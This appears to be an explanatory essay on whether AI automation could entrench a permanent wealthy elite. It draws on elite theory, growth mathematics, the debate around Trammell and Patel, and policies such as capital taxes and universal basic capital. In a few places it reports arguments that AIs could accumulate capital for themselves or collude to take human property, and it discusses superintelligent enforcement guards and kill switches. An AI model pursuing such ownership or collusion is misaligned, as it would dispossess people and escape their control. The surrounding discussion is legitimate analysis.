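# Could AI-driven growth create a lasting new elite? The arguments, and how quickly new elites have formed in the past

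## What counts as a new elite, and how its formation is dated

Artificial intelligence may eventually do most of the work that people are now paid to do. Some economists and writers argue that whoever owns the machines when that happens, and their heirs, could hold most wealth and power permanently. Whether they are right depends partly on economics and partly on how quickly earlier newcomers, such as conquerors, merchants and factory owners, reached the top and how long their families stayed there. Historians' estimates range from about twenty years to several centuries, partly because they date different events.

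### Elite, oligarchy, aristocracy

An elite is a small group whose share of wealth, political power or both is far larger than its share of the population. The economist Vilfredo Pareto brought the word into social science. According to the political theorist Hugo Drochon, in Democracy Paradox's *Hugo Drochon Says Elites Are Inevitable* (2026), Pareto adopted it in 1902 as a neutral name for the few who would still rule under universal suffrage. He wanted a new term because "aristocracy" was associated with the old regime and "class" with Marxism.

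Pareto used "elite" more broadly than people do today. *The circulation of the élites* (2025), which quotes him at length, describes his thought experiment of scoring everyone from 0 to 10 in their own line of activity. The best lawyer gets a 10, as does anyone who has made millions, honestly or not. A swindler who stays out of prison can score as high. The top scorers in each field are its elite. Pareto then distinguished a governing elite, because a chess champion, for example, has little influence over the state.

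Scholars have not agreed on one definition of an elite. In *Taking Stock*, Ajdacic, Schoenberger and colleagues (2026) reviewed 164 empirical articles on elites, found no shared concept and accepted each author's own definition. They treat the sociologist Shamus Khan's wording as the usual starting point: "those with vastly disproportionate control over or access to a resource". Limiting the resource to wealth and political power suits a question about who will own and rule, because it leaves out film stars and most professors.

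Oligarchy, roughly as Aristotle used the word, is rule by a small group whose power rests on its wealth. Many elites get their power in other ways. Gandhi and Martin Luther King, for example, had far more power than ordinary citizens because millions of people admired them. An aristocracy is an elite whose members inherit their position, with the recognition of law or custom. The founder of a giant company might therefore be an oligarch if the money buys a share in government, but the founder's descendants would form an aristocracy only if their claim to the same standing were accepted.

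### Pareto, Michels and Winters

Pareto thought that societies always have a ruling elite but that no elite lasts, and he called history a "graveyard of aristocracies". Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto’s Sociology of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026) recounts his view that nepotism, heredity, privileged schooling and the co-opting of outsiders could not save elites in the long run. In his account, members of an elite help their children into it regardless of ability, so weak people accumulate inside and able people outside. If enough able outsiders can still get in, the elite renews itself gradually. If they can't, a revolution or a foreign enemy eventually replaces it all at once. Sparta kept its citizen body closed to the other classes, declined in numbers and quality, and never recovered from its defeat by Thebes at Leuctra in the 4th century BC.

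He also described the exception. Suppose a governing class, A, absorbs all the cleverest people in a country. The subject class, B, can't outwit A, but it keeps a readiness to use force that clever rulers tend to lose. If A had both the cleverness and the readiness to use force, Pareto wrote, "the dominion of the A's would be perpetual". He thought only a few individuals combined the two, and that B could usually find leaders among disappointed members of A. In these terms, anyone who believes that AI could make an elite permanent is claiming that the A's could have both.

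Pareto's theory that every elite eventually falls includes no timescale. It fits an elite that lasted forty years as well as one that lasted six hundred, so it is little help with dates.

Robert Michels, a sociologist who knew Germany's Social Democratic Party from the inside, asked why a party devoted to equality had come to be run by a handful of leaders. In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, he blamed organisation itself. Ten thousand members cannot meet and debate, so they appoint delegates. The delegates' work grows technical, and the members lose the ability to check it. Eventually the delegates are salaried professionals who are hard to remove. Michels reported that of 141 students at the party's Berlin school for officials in 1910–11, 52 already held posts in the movement, 49 got one on finishing, and 40 went back to manual labour.

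Michels summed up his "iron law" as "Who says organization, says oligarchy". Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (2020), points out that Michels wrote only of a tendency to oligarchy in the German original, and that the 1915 English edition names two forces working against it: better-educated members who criticise their leaders, and competition between parties. Max Weber, Michels's mentor, objected that domination runs in both directions. A shoemaker has power over customers who cannot make boots, and the customers have power over the shoemaker because they pay. Michels's party secretaries had no fortunes, so by the definitions above they were an elite but not an oligarchy. They show that a group can acquire power first and money later, or never.

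Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist at Northwestern University, went back to money. In FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025), an interview, he argues that oligarchs disagree about most policies but share one political aim, which he calls wealth defence: protecting their fortunes from redistribution. How they go about it depends on whether they rule through common institutions or under personal, fragmented rule, and on whether they command violence themselves. La Vie des idées, reviewing his 2011 book *Oligarchy*, describes the four types that result:

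- Warring oligarchs, such as medieval lords, fight for their own property.
- Ruling oligarchs govern jointly, as in the Roman Republic.
- In a sultanistic oligarchy one person, such as Suharto in Indonesia, controls the rest through fear and rewards.
- In a civil oligarchy, for which Winters uses the United States, the state enforces property rights and the rich pay lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to keep their taxes down.

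Winters also thinks that oligarchs are strongest in ordinary years and weakest in wars, economic collapses and epidemics, when leaders will consider measures that people normally laugh at. The weakness soon passes, so opponents who are unprepared miss the chance to use it.

The reviewer in La Vie des idées objects that Winters assumes ancient warlords wanted power to protect their wealth, when they may have wanted wealth to keep power. The reviewer also objects that Winters's definition of oligarchy is so broad that it is hard to say which unequal society it would exclude, and prefers the term "oligarchic elements" for a democracy where the very rich mainly control their own tax rates. The second objection seems right, and it is a good reason to keep "oligarchy" for places where the wealthy actually rule.

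### Richer, replaced or merged

When the largest fortunes grow, the old elite may have got richer, a new one may have replaced it, or the two may have merged through marriage, business partnerships and shared offices. Pareto allowed for both merger and overthrow. Michels thought merger much more likely, with "the old elements incessantly attracting, absorbing, and assimilating the new". *The circulation of the élites* acknowledges that even a revolution almost never wipes out the old elite entirely.

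Wealth totals alone don't show whether an elite is new. If the richest hundred families' share of a country's wealth rises from 20% to 40%, they could be the same hundred families as before, a hundred new ones, or fifty old and fifty new families that have intermarried. To find out, a historian needs to know which families were on the list before, which are on it now, and who married whom.

New names at the top can also mislead. A study of Denmark by Ellersgaard and Larsen, discussed by Ajdacic and colleagues, found that 55% of the people in the core of the country's power elite were newcomers between 2012 and 2017, while the organisations behind that power hardly changed. A new chief executive at an old bank is turnover. A reasonable test for replacement is whether most people at the top come from families outside the old elite and owe their position to something the old elite did not control.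 Scholars disagree about how much change is enough, and the answer can depend on whether they look at office or wealth. Drochon told Democracy Paradox that an outside elite around Donald Trump has completely replaced the established political elite in the United States, but he also places Trump in the richest 1%, which makes Trump a newcomer by office but not by wealth.

### Four stages, four dates

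The formation of a lasting elite breaks down into four stages, each with its own evidence.

| Stage | What happens | It starts when | It ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | A new group acquires a large share of top wealth, by growth or by seizure | its first members appear among the largest fortunes or landholdings | its share of top wealth is large and stops climbing steeply |
| Conversion | The group turns its wealth into influence over government | members first take office, lend to rulers, or fund parties or newspapers | it can regularly obtain the laws it wants and block the ones it doesn't |
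| Closure | Rules or barriers keep newcomers out | the first rule or barrier favours members over entrants | new families all but stop arriving |
| Persistence | The same families keep their position across generations | the first heirs take over | their descendants are no better placed than anyone else |

Closure and persistence together amount to entrenchment: outsiders can no longer displace the elite by ordinary economic or political means.

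Enrichment is the easiest stage to put a date on, because land surveys, tax rolls and lists of the rich record it. The conversion of wealth into influence is harder to date, since influence often goes unrecorded. Ukraine's parliament tried to define it in a 2021 law. *Ukrainian-style oligarchic economies* (Karnowski and Szufel, 2025) describes the law, which counts someone as an oligarch if they meet at least three of four criteria: taking part in public life, having significant influence over the media, owning or controlling a local monopoly, and holding confirmed assets of more than $83 million. More than a hundred Ukrainians met the asset criterion, but that was not enough on its own. The criteria are a decent guide for other countries, though they show only that someone has the means of influence, not whether governments gave way to it. In a democracy, that is usually a matter of degree.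 Prospect reports Winters's argument that voters have equal votes but must contend with unequal wealth.

Laws alone are an unreliable guide to when an elite closed to newcomers. Pareto insisted on the difference between the legal rules of entry and what happens in practice. Athens and Rome at times had hereditary rules that excluded outsiders, but still admitted them through adoption, clientage or a new definition of citizenship. Entry can also be legally open but closed in practice, as when anyone may found a steelworks but the incumbents keep newcomers out by controlling the railway. The economist George Stigler defined a barrier to entry as a cost that a newcomer must bear and existing firms do not. The date of a law therefore marks at best the beginning of closure, and dating the rest requires counting the new families that enter.

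Persistence is measured over generations. If a generation is about thirty years, three of them take ninety, and better technology will not let anyone find out sooner whether the grandchildren of today's founders head the family firm. For an elite still in place, the persistence stage has no end date.

The question of how long a new elite took to form therefore has no single answer. A group of traders might hold most of the big fortunes in a city after 20 years, control its council after 50, and close the council to other families after 150. One historian could truthfully call their rise fast and another slow. The stages also overlap and need not come in order. As Winters notes, some people reach high office first and then use it to get rich. Comparing the date of enrichment in one country with the date of closure in another is meaningless, but it is an easy mistake to make when writing about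 "the rise of" a class.

### The measures

A top wealth share is the percentage of all wealth that the richest 1%, or 0.1%, own. It is the most direct measure of enrichment, but it depends heavily on the denominator. Karnowski and Szufel cite figures showing that oligarchs owned 36 of Ukraine's 100 largest private enterprises in early 2021. The same oligarchs held 12% of company assets, and their companies accounted for 9% of revenues and 4% of employment.

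The Gini coefficient summarizes a whole distribution in one number, from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). For wealth, it is the average gap between every possible pair of people, divided by twice the average wealth. If wealth is equal within each group, the Gini is 0.40 both in a country where 1% of people own 41% of everything and in one where 40% own 80%. The first country has a tiny elite and the second has a large comfortable class, so a Gini on its own is poor evidence that an elite exists.

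The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, mostly as wages. The capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other productive things besides human work. If workers receive 60 of every 100 dollars of income, the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%. These figures don't show how many people own the capital. If everybody in a country owned an equal slice of it, the capital share could reach 100% without producing an elite. The argument that automation would make the distribution of wealth permanent therefore depends on concentrated ownership as well as a rising capital share.

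For persistence, economists use the intergenerational persistence rate, *b*, the fraction of a family's advantage over the average that passes to the next generation. If a family starts with an advantage of *x*, its children can expect *b* times *x*, its grandchildren *b* times that, and after *n* generations:

expected advantage = *bⁿ* × *x*

| Share of the original advantage left | *b* = 0.4 | *b* = 0.75 |
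|---|---|---|
| After one generation | 40% | 75% |
| After two | 16% | 56% |
| After three | 6% | 42% |

Small differences in *b* compound over generations. A family loses nine-tenths of its advantage in about two and a half generations, or roughly 75 years, if *b* is 0.4, and in about eight generations, or 240 years, if *b* is 0.75. Researchers usually measure wealth on a logarithmic scale, so these fractions apply to the logarithm of the family's relative wealth rather than to the money itself. After three generations, a family that started with 100 times the typical fortune would expect to have about 1.3 times the typical fortune if *b* is 0.4, and about seven times if *b* is 0.75.

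The formula describes averages, and individual families vary widely around them. It also assumes that *b* stays constant and that grandparents matter only through parents. Both assumptions are doubtful for an elite that has just closed itself to newcomers, since closure is an attempt to raise *b*. A strictly permanent elite would need *b* to equal 1, and economists dispute how close to 1 it has come in real societies.

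## How automation could make an early lead in wealth permanent

A family keeps its advantage for ever only if its persistence rate, *b*, is at least 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by Philip Trammell, an economist now at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, argues that AI could make this happen. They take their model from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who they think was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

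Trammell and Patel imagine AI and robots good enough to replace workers in making anything people want. In their scenario, almost all income goes to the owners of capital. Rich people save more of their income than others and earn higher returns, so their share of the capital keeps growing. Machines also replace entrepreneurs, so human founders stop creating rival fortunes, and heirs inherit the existing ones. Without heavy redistribution, nearly everything ends up with whoever was richest when machines replaced workers, or with the thriftiest of their heirs. They do not predict when this would happen.

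### Piketty and his critics

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or an heir's overspending interrupts it. The rich save more, and people with large fortunes can hire better managers and make investments that small savers can't. For example, between 1980 and 2010, the larger an American university's endowment was at the start, the higher the return it earned.

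Concentrated ownership of something affects income inequality only if that thing produces a lot of income. Two firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, as Trammell and Patel point out, but this affects hardly anyone's place in the income distribution. Capital income has historically made up 20–40% of national income in rich countries. For Piketty's spiral to work, that share has to rise as the rich accumulate more capital, and most economists think it hasn't.

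Their reason is that capital needs workers. A third hammer adds little when there are only two hands to use it, and each hand becomes more valuable when hammers are plentiful. Trammell and Patel compare capitalists to the owners of oases in a desert. Any one owner gains by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses and they earn less in total than when they started. Everyone who drinks water benefits. Similarly, when the rich all accumulate faster, returns fall, wages rise and the capital share shrinks.

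Most of the evidence supports the critics. Knoblach and colleagues (2019), whom Trammell and Patel cite, reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital does not readily substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. If machines could already multiply usefully without extra workers, each improvement in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

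Piketty's contrary evidence came from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the middle of the 20th century than before or since. The critics' theory implies that capital's share of income should have risen as a result, but it dipped. This is weak evidence for a general law, though, because both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and Matthew Rognlie argued in 2014 that the anomaly disappears after leaving out housing and correcting for depreciation and prices.

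Politics also worked against the concentration of wealth. According to *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Marx went wrong because he did not foresee how liberal institutions would respond to industrial inequality: democracies built welfare states, and a coal miner's successor might become an ultrasound technician. Such a response requires that people without capital still have votes that count and something to sell.

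### When machines can replace workers

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily capital can replace labour. For example, if wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment relative to labour, the elasticity is about 2 (Albrecht 2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). Most estimates are well below 1.

A standard production function shows why 1 is the dividing line. Let *K* be capital, *L* labour, *a* the weight on capital and σ the elasticity, and let *p* = 1 − 1/σ. Then

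output = (*a* × *K*ᵖ + (1 − *a*) × *L*ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ

If firms pay for capital and labour according to what an extra unit of each adds to output, and *k* is capital per worker as a multiple of today's level, then

capital share = *a* × *k*ᵖ / (*a* × *k*ᵖ + 1 − *a*)

Suppose that *a* is 0.35, so that capital starts with 35% of income.

| Capital per worker | Capital share if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
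|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 10 times as much | 5% | 35% | 63% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 35% | 84% |

If capital grows tenfold and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, total capital income falls by almost four-fifths and wages roughly double. If the elasticity is 2, capital income rises more than fivefold. Wages still rise by about 75%, so workers can get richer even as their share of income falls from 65% to 37%.

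Trammell and Patel expect AI to push the elasticity above 1 eventually, because a robot that needs no operator is still useful when there are a billion others. Full automation, where machines could do all paid work at least as well and as cheaply as people, would certainly raise it that far. But they think full automation isn't necessary. People could go on performing in theatres and playing football, as long as buyers regarded some machine-made alternative as a fairly close substitute.

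A lot depends on that proviso. If people insist on human nurses, teachers or athletes, and spend more and more on them as everything else gets cheaper, labour will remain the bottleneck and its share of income could even rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Trammell and Patel accept that it would happen if AI were only a very powerful tool. Their prediction depends on how well machines will substitute for people, and the historical estimates can't settle that because they all come from economies in which machines needed people.

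### Who owns the capital now

A high capital share creates an elite only where ownership is concentrated, as it is in the United States. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient of US incomes before redistribution at 0.42 and that of wealth at 0.75. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and every kind of wealth paid the same return, the income Gini would rise to 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

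Trammell and Patel think it would go higher, since some kinds of capital will gain much more than others. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house around Kansas City isn't used to build robots or run data centres. Companies will gain most, and the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares while the poorest 50% own 1%. Private companies have even fewer owners. From the figures for public shares, Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini of about 0.9, but they treat everyone within each group as equal, so the true number is probably well above that.

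The owners of AI companies may not be the main winners. New technology has usually enriched its users more than its developers. Most of the growth from railways, for instance, went to people who could now move their goods cheaply, rather than to the railways' owners. The people who are richest "when the transition occurs" could own land, power stations or something that nobody now thinks of as an AI investment.

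### How fast fortunes would pull apart

Take two fortunes whose owners live entirely on their returns. Both earn *r* a year. One owner saves a fraction *s₁* of that income and the other a smaller fraction *s₂*. The fortunes then grow at about *s₁* × *r* and *s₂* × *r*, so the ratio between them grows at

(*s₁* − *s₂*) × *r*

and doubles every 0.69 / ((*s₁* − *s₂*) × *r*) years. Suppose that one owner saves 80% and the other 60%.

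| Annual return | Time for the ratio to double | Time for it to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69 years | 460 years |
| 30% | under 12 years | 77 years |

At returns like today's, a wealth gap widens so slowly that there are centuries for wars, taxes or wasteful heirs to interrupt it. A hundredfold gap opens within one long lifetime if returns are 30% a year, but that is a strong assumption. If machines lost 30% of their value a year, each dollar's worth would have to bring in about 60 cents a year to yield that return.

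If both owners save the same fraction, the ratio never changes, so *b* equals 1 and the elite is permanent but doesn't pull further ahead. Laine predicts roughly this outcome in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, arguing that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers. Trammell and Patel predict that the gap will keep widening because the rich have tended to save more. Nobody is sure why they do, but the reason hardly matters in this model, because people who persistently save more than others eventually own most of the capital.

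The formula also implies that fast growth helps thrifty outsiders as much as thrifty insiders, which is a problem for predictions of a permanent set of rich families. At a return of 30%, a family that had a thousandth of a rival's fortune but saved 20 percentage points more of its income would catch up in about 115 years. At 5%, it would need nearly 700. A higher return on large fortunes could stop such a family from catching up. If the smaller family saved 80% of its income and earned 30%, while the rival saved 60% and earned 40%, both fortunes would grow at 24% a year and the gap would never close.

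The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that the rich will keep earning higher returns. Trammell and Patel's best evidence for it is the growth of private companies, whose shares ordinary savers usually can't buy. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Much of a modern firm's value lies in secret technology that outsiders find hard to assess, so large investors who can examine it will pay more than the public would. If a few people eventually owned almost everything, firms would also have little reason to list publicly to raise the small amount of money everyone else had. But AI could make secret technology easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this and expect the gap in returns to narrow or widen depending on which force is stronger, but not to vanish.

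### Founders and heirs

At present, new fortunes keep displacing old ones. Small young firms grow very fast, partly by taking customers from established companies. Their founders and early employees get a large part of the gain, and the biggest investors of the previous generation get only some of it. If AI systems start the companies instead, the founders' share would go to whoever owns the AI. Pareto's able outsiders would then have no business to start, and working for a living would be no better a way into the elite.

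Automation would also change inheritance. Today young people save out of their wages, and the capital they build up raises the wages of the next generation. If wages became a trivial part of income, a child's financial position would depend on how much the parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on. A family that spent its fortune could almost never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the rich to limit what their heirs can spend, through trusts that pay an income but protect the principal, and perhaps through AI agents that follow a set investment policy even if the family objects. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but this would hardly slow a fund growing at 30% a year.

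A rich family could still lose its lead by investing too cautiously and falling behind, or too boldly and eventually going bankrupt. The Kelly rule picks the portfolio that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and can choose from the same investments, people who follow something close to this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run. The lasting elite would then be the families who started rich and kept investing this way, which might exclude most of the families who started rich.

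The gaps between rich and poor countries could become permanent in the same way. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because importing machinery and know-how made their workers much more productive. If machines no longer need workers, a country's relative income will depend mainly on how much capital it started with. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

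### Must the capital share reach 100%?

Albrecht, an economist, agrees that easier substitution would raise the capital share but doubts that the share would reach 100%. People add to the stock of capital only while the return covers the cost of replacing what wears out or becomes obsolete and also compensates savers for waiting. He puts the compensation for savers at 3–5% a year. Replacement could cost about 30% a year for AI hardware, mostly because next year's chips make this year's hard to rent out. Capital would therefore have to keep earning about 33% a year, however much of it already existed, for accumulation to continue. If the return fell below that, perhaps because land or energy ran short, accumulation would stop, with the capital share at, say, 70% or 80%.

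The production function above supports Albrecht's argument. With an elasticity of 2, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, though never below 35% of its starting level. If machines initially earned 12% a year before depreciation, the floor would be about 4%, too little to cover even the 5–10% depreciation that economists used to assume for ordinary equipment. So even if machines can easily replace workers, capital can't accumulate endlessly unless each dollar of machinery also becomes much more productive. AI may well achieve that, but Albrecht argues that faster progress also makes existing machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return needed to cover depreciation.

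He describes another route to 100%, in which machines replace people so perfectly that labour becomes worthless. But perfect substitution alone doesn't seem enough to produce that result. In the textbook version, a worker still earns whatever an equivalent machine would. Labour's share falls to nothing only if the machines multiply or improve without limit, so this route also depends on accumulation.

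His argument seriously weakens the claim that the rich would own "approximately everything", but it does less to weaken the claim that an elite would form. If everyone earned the same wage and capital stayed as concentrated as US wealth is now, a capital share of 70% would produce an income Gini of about 0.53, well above today's 0.42. But people could still save part of their wages, so outsiders could still get rich without inheriting wealth.

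### Would people still own it?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (January 2026), agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises and calls it basic maths. He objects to their unstated assumptions that humans will survive and do well in a world of vastly more capable machines, remain the main owners of capital, and make sensible decisions about it while AIs outthink them. He also objects to the assumption that someone will enforce humans' property rights indefinitely, however large their holdings become.

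Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this combination is so unlikely that arguing about inequality among humans misses the main problem. He argues that if the law lets AIs own property, the best investors will be AIs acting for themselves, and they will end up with the capital. If it doesn't, AIs will find it hard to trade, and the property system may stop working. Even AIs that respected one another's property might agree to take what humans own. He points out that this has often happened to wealthy groups without power. He thinks Albrecht's discussion of depreciation is irrelevant if machines have replaced all workers.

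*On Owning Galaxies* makes a similar objection to people who expect their shares in AI companies to buy them moons. A commenter replied that AI companies are training systems to follow a written specification, and have no reason to switch to ones that would pursue the good of humanity and redistribute all wealth. On that view, existing property might well survive. That is a fair reason to take Trammell and Patel's scenario seriously, but not to treat it as the default.

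Even if these objections are right, wealth would not necessarily be widely shared. AIs, or a small group in control of them, could hold it instead of the heirs of today's shareholders, because shares are worth something only while somebody with enough force is willing to honour them.

### Taxes, children and moons

Scott Alexander replied to Laine in a 2025 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, listing eight reasons to doubt that today's distribution of wealth would freeze. Of these, he thinks taxation has a good chance of preventing it. He argues that voters put up with large fortunes partly because capitalism needs them for growth, and might be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". If no company or coalition had enough AI power to overthrow the government, ordinary democratic rules would still apply, and a high enough tax on capital would even out fortunes over time.

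Another of his reasons is that fortunes are divided among children. A tycoon with four children leaves each a quarter, and if they do the same, each grandchild gets a sixteenth. Alexander doubts that this would matter much, since returns would be enormous and some of the rich would have few children. In the divergence formula, the effect depends on how many more children the rich have than other people. If they have twice as many per parent, division halves an heir's relative wealth every generation. Over 30 years, a 20-point gap in saving multiplies a family's relative wealth by 1.35 at an ordinary return of 5%, which isn't enough to make up for the halving. At a boom-time return of 30%, the same gap multiplies it by six, which is more than enough.

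He also suggests that the sharpest divide might be between generations. If the government paid everyone $50,000 a year and investments grew a thousandfold in the first year of the boom, anyone who invested half the payment would have $25 million a year later. People born after the boom would never get that chance. So equal payments wouldn't guarantee equal wealth, even among people who started with nothing.

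Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten in early 2026, makes light of the popular worry in Silicon Valley that anyone who isn't rich by the time AI takes over will belong to a "permanent underclass". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander jokes that the worst the merely well-off can expect is a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

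Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* (January 2026) separates relative from absolute poverty. If the economy and the stock market both grow 100-fold, $25,000 in stocks becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could keep their present standard of living if the rich passed on 1% of the new total, since 1% of an economy 100 times larger equals the whole of today's. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans currently redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. The post concedes that people who lose their jobs early could fare very badly before the growth arrives.

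The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that ordinary savers can buy into the growth, and the rise of private companies puts that in doubt. It also addresses a narrower question than the one Trammell and Patel ask, because someone who owns a moon may be comfortable but have no say in anything. Alexander accepts this, and counts oligarchy and coups by AI executives among the serious dangers. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He would happily let others own galaxies if he were far richer himself and politically secure, but he thinks people are often right to fear inequality because wealth turns into power. Patel disagrees with him and considers such inequality hard to justify even when everyone is rich.

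### Claims on other galaxies

This debate extends to other galaxies because much of the energy and material that a fully automated economy could use lies beyond Earth and has no owner. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize these resources and make its lead permanent. The energy available in the solar system is around a billion times what reaches Earth as sunlight, so the first to take it could outgrow everyone else.

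The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) includes a plan to share out galaxies by auction. The forecasting group recommends the scenario rather than predicting it. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Meanwhile, every citizen receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The auction appears in an epilogue and a supplement. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that the team kept it out of the main story for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington.

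In the epilogue, everyone gets a claim on a tiny fraction of the reachable universe and may sell it. Critics object that the rich would buy up these claims with their existing assets on Earth, turning one decade's distribution of wealth into permanent ownership of the cosmos. They propose banning sales, or leaving most of space unallocated for later generations to share out. They also reject the comparison with owning a slightly smaller moon, because if energy can extend life, someone with a thousandth of the energy could die a thousand times sooner.

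A commenter in a discussion of *AI 2040* doubted that many people would sell their shares of the universe, because a ten-billionth of it is a great deal to give up. The commenter also thought there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, even of those with little interest in space, and was more worried that religious fundamentalists and other fanatics would keep their shares and run large parts of the universe by their own rules. How many people would sell depends on how soon sales are allowed and how poor the sellers are at the time.

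Someone would have to enforce claims to other galaxies over distances that light takes millions of years to cross. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from the *AI 2040* supplement, in which every colonising spacecraft would carry a superintelligent guard able to overpower anybody in the new colony and stop them from seizing other people's property. The paper acknowledges that this would lock in whatever rules the guards started with, and comes down tentatively against the idea unless there were very strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow code. Permanent property rights seem to need an equally permanent police force, and the people who wrote its instructions would matter more than the buyers of the galaxies.

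### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel favour Piketty's own remedy, a steep, progressive global tax on capital. The divergence formula gives a rough rate. To cancel a 20-point gap in saving rates, the tax would have to take an extra 1% of the larger fortune each year at a return of 5%, and an extra 6% at a return of 30%, assuming that the owners didn't change their habits.

Redistribution would become easier to justify, because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard or start a company, and voters tend to regard inherited income as less deserved than wages. But it would also do more harm to growth. Today the economy grows mainly through better technology, so lower saving has little effect on the long-run growth rate. Once machines can build machines, saving drives growth, and a tax that discourages saving slows growth permanently. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances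 especially, because about half of what people leave is money they did not live long enough to spend, and taxing that money discourages saving less. Mowshowitz replies that the very rich may not die in a world this advanced, in which case an inheritance tax would not reach them.

Capital can also leave a country that raises taxes on it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines in place and puts all new investment into the other country. At a return of 5%, the low-tax country takes around a decade to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other, and at 100% it takes a year. Robot factories don't need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, including international waters and eventually space.

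Governments have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States broke Swiss banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. But Switzerland was small, and today a country's population limits the size of its economy. In an automated world, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel can only hope that AI will make it easier to monitor and enforce international agreements.

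Albrecht thinks the tax would hurt workers even if every country adopted it. Savers require a certain return after tax. If a tax pushes the return below that level, they spend their money instead of investing it, and capital becomes scarcer until the pre-tax return rises enough to make up for the tax. With fewer machines, workers produce less and earn less. The harm is greater when capital and labor are easy to substitute for each other, because firms then cut back on capital more sharply when it becomes more expensive. He argues that the same features that let capital accumulate explosively also let it escape taxation.

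In the standard model he is right, and giving the revenue to workers wouldn't help them, because over the long run their wages fall by more than the tax raises. The tax also shrinks the fortunes of the rich, so it reduces inequality while leaving workers a little poorer. His argument is much weaker at Trammell and Patel's endpoint, where technology fixes the return on capital at a level above what savers require. The return can't rise to compensate them for a tax, so the owners of capital bear it, and the economy grows more slowly. A capital tax could therefore be harmful in the early decades of automation and useful later, when the rich may have become too powerful to tax.

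Other taxes avoid some of these problems. A tax on land and minerals can't drive them abroad, but they earn only about 5% of income, so the tax can't raise more than that. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. But it would let ownership of capital concentrate, so it suits people who care about living standards better than those who care about power. Trammell and Patel also consider requiring the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, which Mowshowitz expects would cause colossal waste.

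### Sharing the capital itself

Governments would still have to decide what form the money should take when they give it out. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the machines that produce the income. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots able to do practically all human work.)

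| Scheme | What people receive | Their control over capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Only through voting for those who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on capital that the state owns | Through the state, which votes as a shareholder wherever a firm moves |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Their own votes and dividends, without the state in between |
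| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that can shut down particular machines | Direct and physical |

The kill switch is an extreme example of the principle. Workers can now stop production by going on strike, and a kill switch would let citizens of an automated country do the same by switching off their machines. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous.

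Control may not matter this much. Every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little economic value, mainly the old and the disabled, and such payments could continue indefinitely. People who wanted shares could also buy them with a cash income. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might hand out capital anyway. People may save too little because they are used to being able to earn. Widespread ownership may protect everyone from domination by a few, including those who would rather have had the cash. A single large fund can also invest in private companies that are closed to small investors.

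Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would start earlier, by encouraging people around the world to buy shares in companies developing AGI and protecting those companies against expropriation. This could spread ownership before the largest gains arrive, but people with no savings would get nothing unless someone bought shares for them.

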